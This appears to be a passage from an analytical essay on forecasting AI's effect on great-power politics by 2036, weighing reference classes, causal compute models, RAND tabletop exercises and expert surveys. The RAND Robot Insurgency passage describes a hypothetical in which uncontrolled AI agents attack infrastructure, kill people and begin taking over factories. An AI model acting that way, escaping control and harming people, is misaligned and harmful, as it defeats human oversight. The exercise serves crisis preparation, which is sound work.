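3. List the other likenesses and differences, as Neustadt and May advised.
4. Group the precedents into several reference classes, and estimate how often the outcome occurs in each.
5. Give each class a weight, and publish the weights with the reasons for them.
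6. Name the observations that would change the weights, and by how much.

The second step matters most, because Muehlhauser thinks a reference class works best when its cases have a causal structure similar to the case being forecast. The slow gains from electricity, for example, are a good guide wherever an army or company has to reorganize before it benefits from AI, but a much poorer one where AI improves software that people already use.

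### An illustrative forecast

Suppose two people want to estimate the chance that AI will fundamentally change the strategic order by the end of 2036. They first need a definition. They might agree to answer yes if AI is a main cause of at least one of these changes:

- The ranking changes. China's economic output relative to America's, adjusted for prices, rises by half or falls by a third, or a third country comes to have one of the two largest military budgets.
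- The rules change. The way great powers threaten, fight and avoid fighting one another changes as much as it did in the first ten years after Hiroshima.

If China's economy grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than America's, the ratio would rise by 28 percent in ten years, so an ordinary trend would not count. The other judgements are less mechanical, so the forecasters could leave them to a panel of fifteen historians and political scientists from several countries, chosen now, and require ten of them to agree.

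The percentages and weights in the table are invented for illustration. Each weight is the forecaster's probability that AI will behave like the members of that class.

| Reference class | Chance of a fundamental change within ten years | Weight if one expects slow change | Contribution | Weight if one expects a sudden break | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weapons | 5% | 0.4 | 2 points | 0.2 | 1 point |
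| General-purpose technologies | 15% | 0.4 | 6 points | 0.3 | 4.5 points |
| Nuclear-like breaks | 60% | 0.2 | 12 points | 0.5 | 30 points |
| Forecast | | | 20% | | 35.5% |

The two forecasters agree about every precedent but end up 15.5 points apart because they disagree about which precedents AI resembles. Arguing about the history of single weapons would hardly help them. Doubling the figure for single weapons to 10 percent would raise their forecasts by only two points and one point, whereas moving a tenth of the total weight from single weapons to nuclear-like breaks would add 5.5 points to a forecast.

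Only the 60 percent rate is worth arguing about at length. Lowering it to 40 percent would cut the higher forecast by ten points, to 25.5 percent. The 60 percent rate is also the least reliable, because the atomic bomb is the only clear member of its class and one case can't establish a frequency. The bomb qualifies here because it changed the rules. If the definition counted only changes in the ranking, the bomb would be excluded and 60 percent would look much too high.

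The calculation also assumes that AI belongs to exactly one class, but AI could provide new weapons, spread slowly through the economy and still cause a sudden break. A comment on Muehlhauser's post mentions machine-learning tests in which methods that allowed for mixtures of models outperformed methods that assumed only one model was right.

The sixth step makes the weights easier to test. Suppose both forecasters agree to watch whether AI research runs at three times its old pace by the end of 2028. They think this has a 60 percent chance if AI is like the bomb, and a 20 percent chance if it is like either of the other classes. If it happens, someone who began with the slow-change weights should raise the weight on nuclear-like breaks from 0.2 to 0.43, which gives a forecast of 31 percent. If it doesn't, the weight should fall to 0.11 and the forecast to 16 percent.

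Intermediate tests like this are necessary because the final outcome would do little to show which forecast was better. A change in the strategic order by 2036 is only 1.8 times as likely under the higher forecast as under the lower one, and no change is only 1.2 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher. Foretell, a project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also used crowd forecasting alongside longer-term scenarios. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, the center wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and tension between the United States and China, including one in which globalization breaks down.

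### Does the choice of reference class decide the answer?

A critic could say that the choice of the three classes largely settled the forecast. People who write about forecasting have argued over this for two decades, with AI as one of their main examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objected in a mailing-list exchange with the economist Robin Hanson that people tend to choose analogies after they have decided what the answer should be (Yudkowsky 2005, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). He thought no past situation was similar enough to AI to allow an outside view.

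Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) gives three examples of reference classes for AI that improves itself. One blogger classed belief in such AI with prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true, and concluded that nothing would happen. Hanson classed it with earlier accelerations in growth. By his figures, the human population doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated to a next stage in which it would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which the earlier pace of change was no guide. He calls this sort of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's reference class with one of its own.

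Yudkowsky accepts outside views when there are many similar cases. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who didn't expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. A forecaster would therefore do better to ask when a shopper finished last year and ignore the plan. Nobody has a comparable record for machines that do AI research, so Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes there and draw only vague conclusions.

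Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He thinks the important question is how well grounded a category is. Because new mechanisms and theories are very easy to invent, he prefers categories that a community of researchers has already found useful on familiar problems. By this standard, general-purpose technologies, which economists have studied for decades, deserve more trust than nuclear-like breaks, a class based mainly on one event. But a category can work well on familiar cases and still fail on a new one, which is what the two men disagree about.

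Daniel Kokotajlo, who compared AI with the conquistadors in 2020, later criticized how people use the term "outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists several different things that people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and rejecting an idea because it sounds strange. Many of these benefit from the good reputation of real reference classes without having a data set. Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it can rely on fewer cases and weaker similarities. Most comparisons between AI and the Cold War are analogies in this sense. He recommended dropping the term "outside view" altogether, but a commenter replied that people misuse many useful words and that it would be enough to ask them what they mean.

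Kokotajlo also rejects averaging several methods with weights chosen by intuition, which he says is not what Tetlock recommends. The worked example above does something close to this. *Combining Forecasts*, a technical tutorial, offers a more disciplined method. The forecaster first corrects each class's estimate for its expected bias, then weights it by the inverse of its variance, so a class whose errors are typically twice as large as another's gets a quarter of the weight. This works well if past forecasts show how large the errors are. For AI and world politics, a forecaster would have to guess the size of the errors as well.

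Even if a forecaster gives every class equal weight, the forecast still depends on how someone divides the precedents into classes. With equal weights, the three classes in the example give 27 percent. If a sceptic splits single weapons into missile defences, rail guns and lasers, each with a 5 percent chance, there are five classes and the forecast falls to 18 percent, although the sceptic has added no evidence.

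The best reply to these objections is that publishing the weights exposes a choice that other forecasters make without stating it. Someone who calls AI "the new electricity" has in effect given one class a weight of 1. Readers can ask for the reasons behind published weights, or replace them and see how much the forecast changes. A forecaster can still choose weights to get a desired answer. Setting the weights before seeing the result helps reduce this risk, as does having someone who disagrees with the forecaster choose some of the classes.

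*Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 post by a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments), argues that every reference class depends on a theory. To predict how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might look at North Korean men of his age, while a political scientist might look at dictators. A class of dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi would contain only Kim. The post recommends using several models, but one commenter was disappointed that it did not explain how to choose between them. The superforecaster doubted that assigning weights was the right answer, and expected that combining reference classes with causal understanding would work better in difficult fields.

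### Causal models

A causal model divides a forecast into steps that people can check separately. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, begins *Why America Wins* by assuming that ability in AI depends on how much computing power a single project has. In the paper's scenario, China has 15 percent of the world's AI computing power and puts two thirds of it into one national project, giving that project 10 percent of the world total. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, so the group forecasts a modest American lead.

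A forecaster can correct a model like this with new data, without having to argue about precedents such as electricity or the bomb. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If China's share is 10 percent, the same degree of concentration would give its national project about 7 percent. The leading American company would then have two to three times as much computing power as the Chinese project, instead of one and a half to two times.

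The steps that matter most for world politics are harder to check. A lead in computing power changes the strategic order only if it produces better AI, if a government can use that AI, and if rivals cannot respond in time. Judging each step may require history, so a forecaster's assumptions often still rely on precedents.

Forecasts from causal models can also change quickly. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months in 2026, partly because of data on new AI models. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a shift of more than a year in three months suggests that nobody should rely on the exact date.

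### RAND's Day After exercises

A scenario exercise starts with an event, and participants decide what they would do about it. RAND used the Day After format for other security problems before applying it to AI. Ten to 16 people play senior American officials for two hours, with no preparation needed. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads them through two stages of a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they have to recommend a response to the president. Notetakers record which judgements the recommendations depend on, and which plans and abilities the players wish they had.

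In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government help. Participants often wanted to invest in the company and relax energy rules, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to classified data. Predd and colleagues found that participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow China's down, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

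The Robot Insurgency scenario begins when a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and thought the United States should prepare for Chinese action against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an uncontrolled AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to keep it from spreading. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled agents were responsible and had begun to take over factories.

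These exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the designers choose what happens. The cyberattack was set in late 2025 or early 2026. No such attack came, but this doesn't count against the exercise. Girven, who works on the series, wrote in October 2025 that its purpose was to prepare people, not to predict events. By then his team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs.

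It is also unclear how closely the players resemble the people who would make decisions in a real crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 participants across the four runs of that exercise. Only 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in a single run, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes using the method with 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

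A forecaster weighing precedents can best use the exercises to find measures that make sense under any set of weights. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted to strengthen the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications regardless of who had attacked. A government could likewise take these steps whether it put the chance of fundamental change at 20 percent or 35.5 percent.

### What experts and crowds expect

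Surveys are another way to check a forecast based on precedents. In November and December 2025 the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, asked 447 geostrategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries about the world in 2036. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58 percent expected AGI by then, but only 7 percent thought the United States would be the dominant power, and 4 percent thought China would. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47 percent expected AGI without a single dominant power. Most of those who expected AGI evidently do not think it would quickly give one state control over the others.

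These figures are the shares of respondents who chose each answer, not probabilities. Someone who saw a 40 percent chance of American dominance could still have picked another answer as more likely. The definition in the worked example requires AI to be a main cause because the strategic order could also be transformed for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as a world war, which more than 40 percent of respondents expected by 2036. A majority can also be wrong, and at least one majority view in the survey has been disputed. Most respondents expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036, but Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, economics specialists at the Atlantic Council, replied that at 2025 growth rates China would not pass the United States until 2041, measured at market exchange rates.

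In a survey, the Council on Foreign Relations asked more directly who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal analysed 362 responses from April to June 2026 in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents moved a slider that ran from two or three builders to dozens. Forty-six percent leaned towards concentration and 54 percent towards wide distribution. Only 10 percent were near the middle, so the average would describe a view that few held. Concentration was expected by 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and 32 percent of those aged 65 or older. Most respondents were North American. Many were also over 65, so a younger group might have reversed the result.

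Brandt and Segal also asked what would change people's minds, which is the sixth step of the procedure. More than 60 percent said a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate the ability to build advanced AI. More than 65 percent said a major release of a downloadable model would spread it.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports probability forecasts from 339 experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About half the variation in these forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies have warned about. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups had raised their expectations of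 AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
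|---|---|---|
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the total risk of such a catastrophe this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Experts also estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Such a change could alter alliances even if no state wins a race. As in the worked example, a forecaster who wants a single forecast would have to estimate how likely rapid progress is.

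The same survey shows why the wording of a question matters. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed two days before Washington's June 12 order to Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order as such a restriction, because it applied to models that Anthropic had already released.
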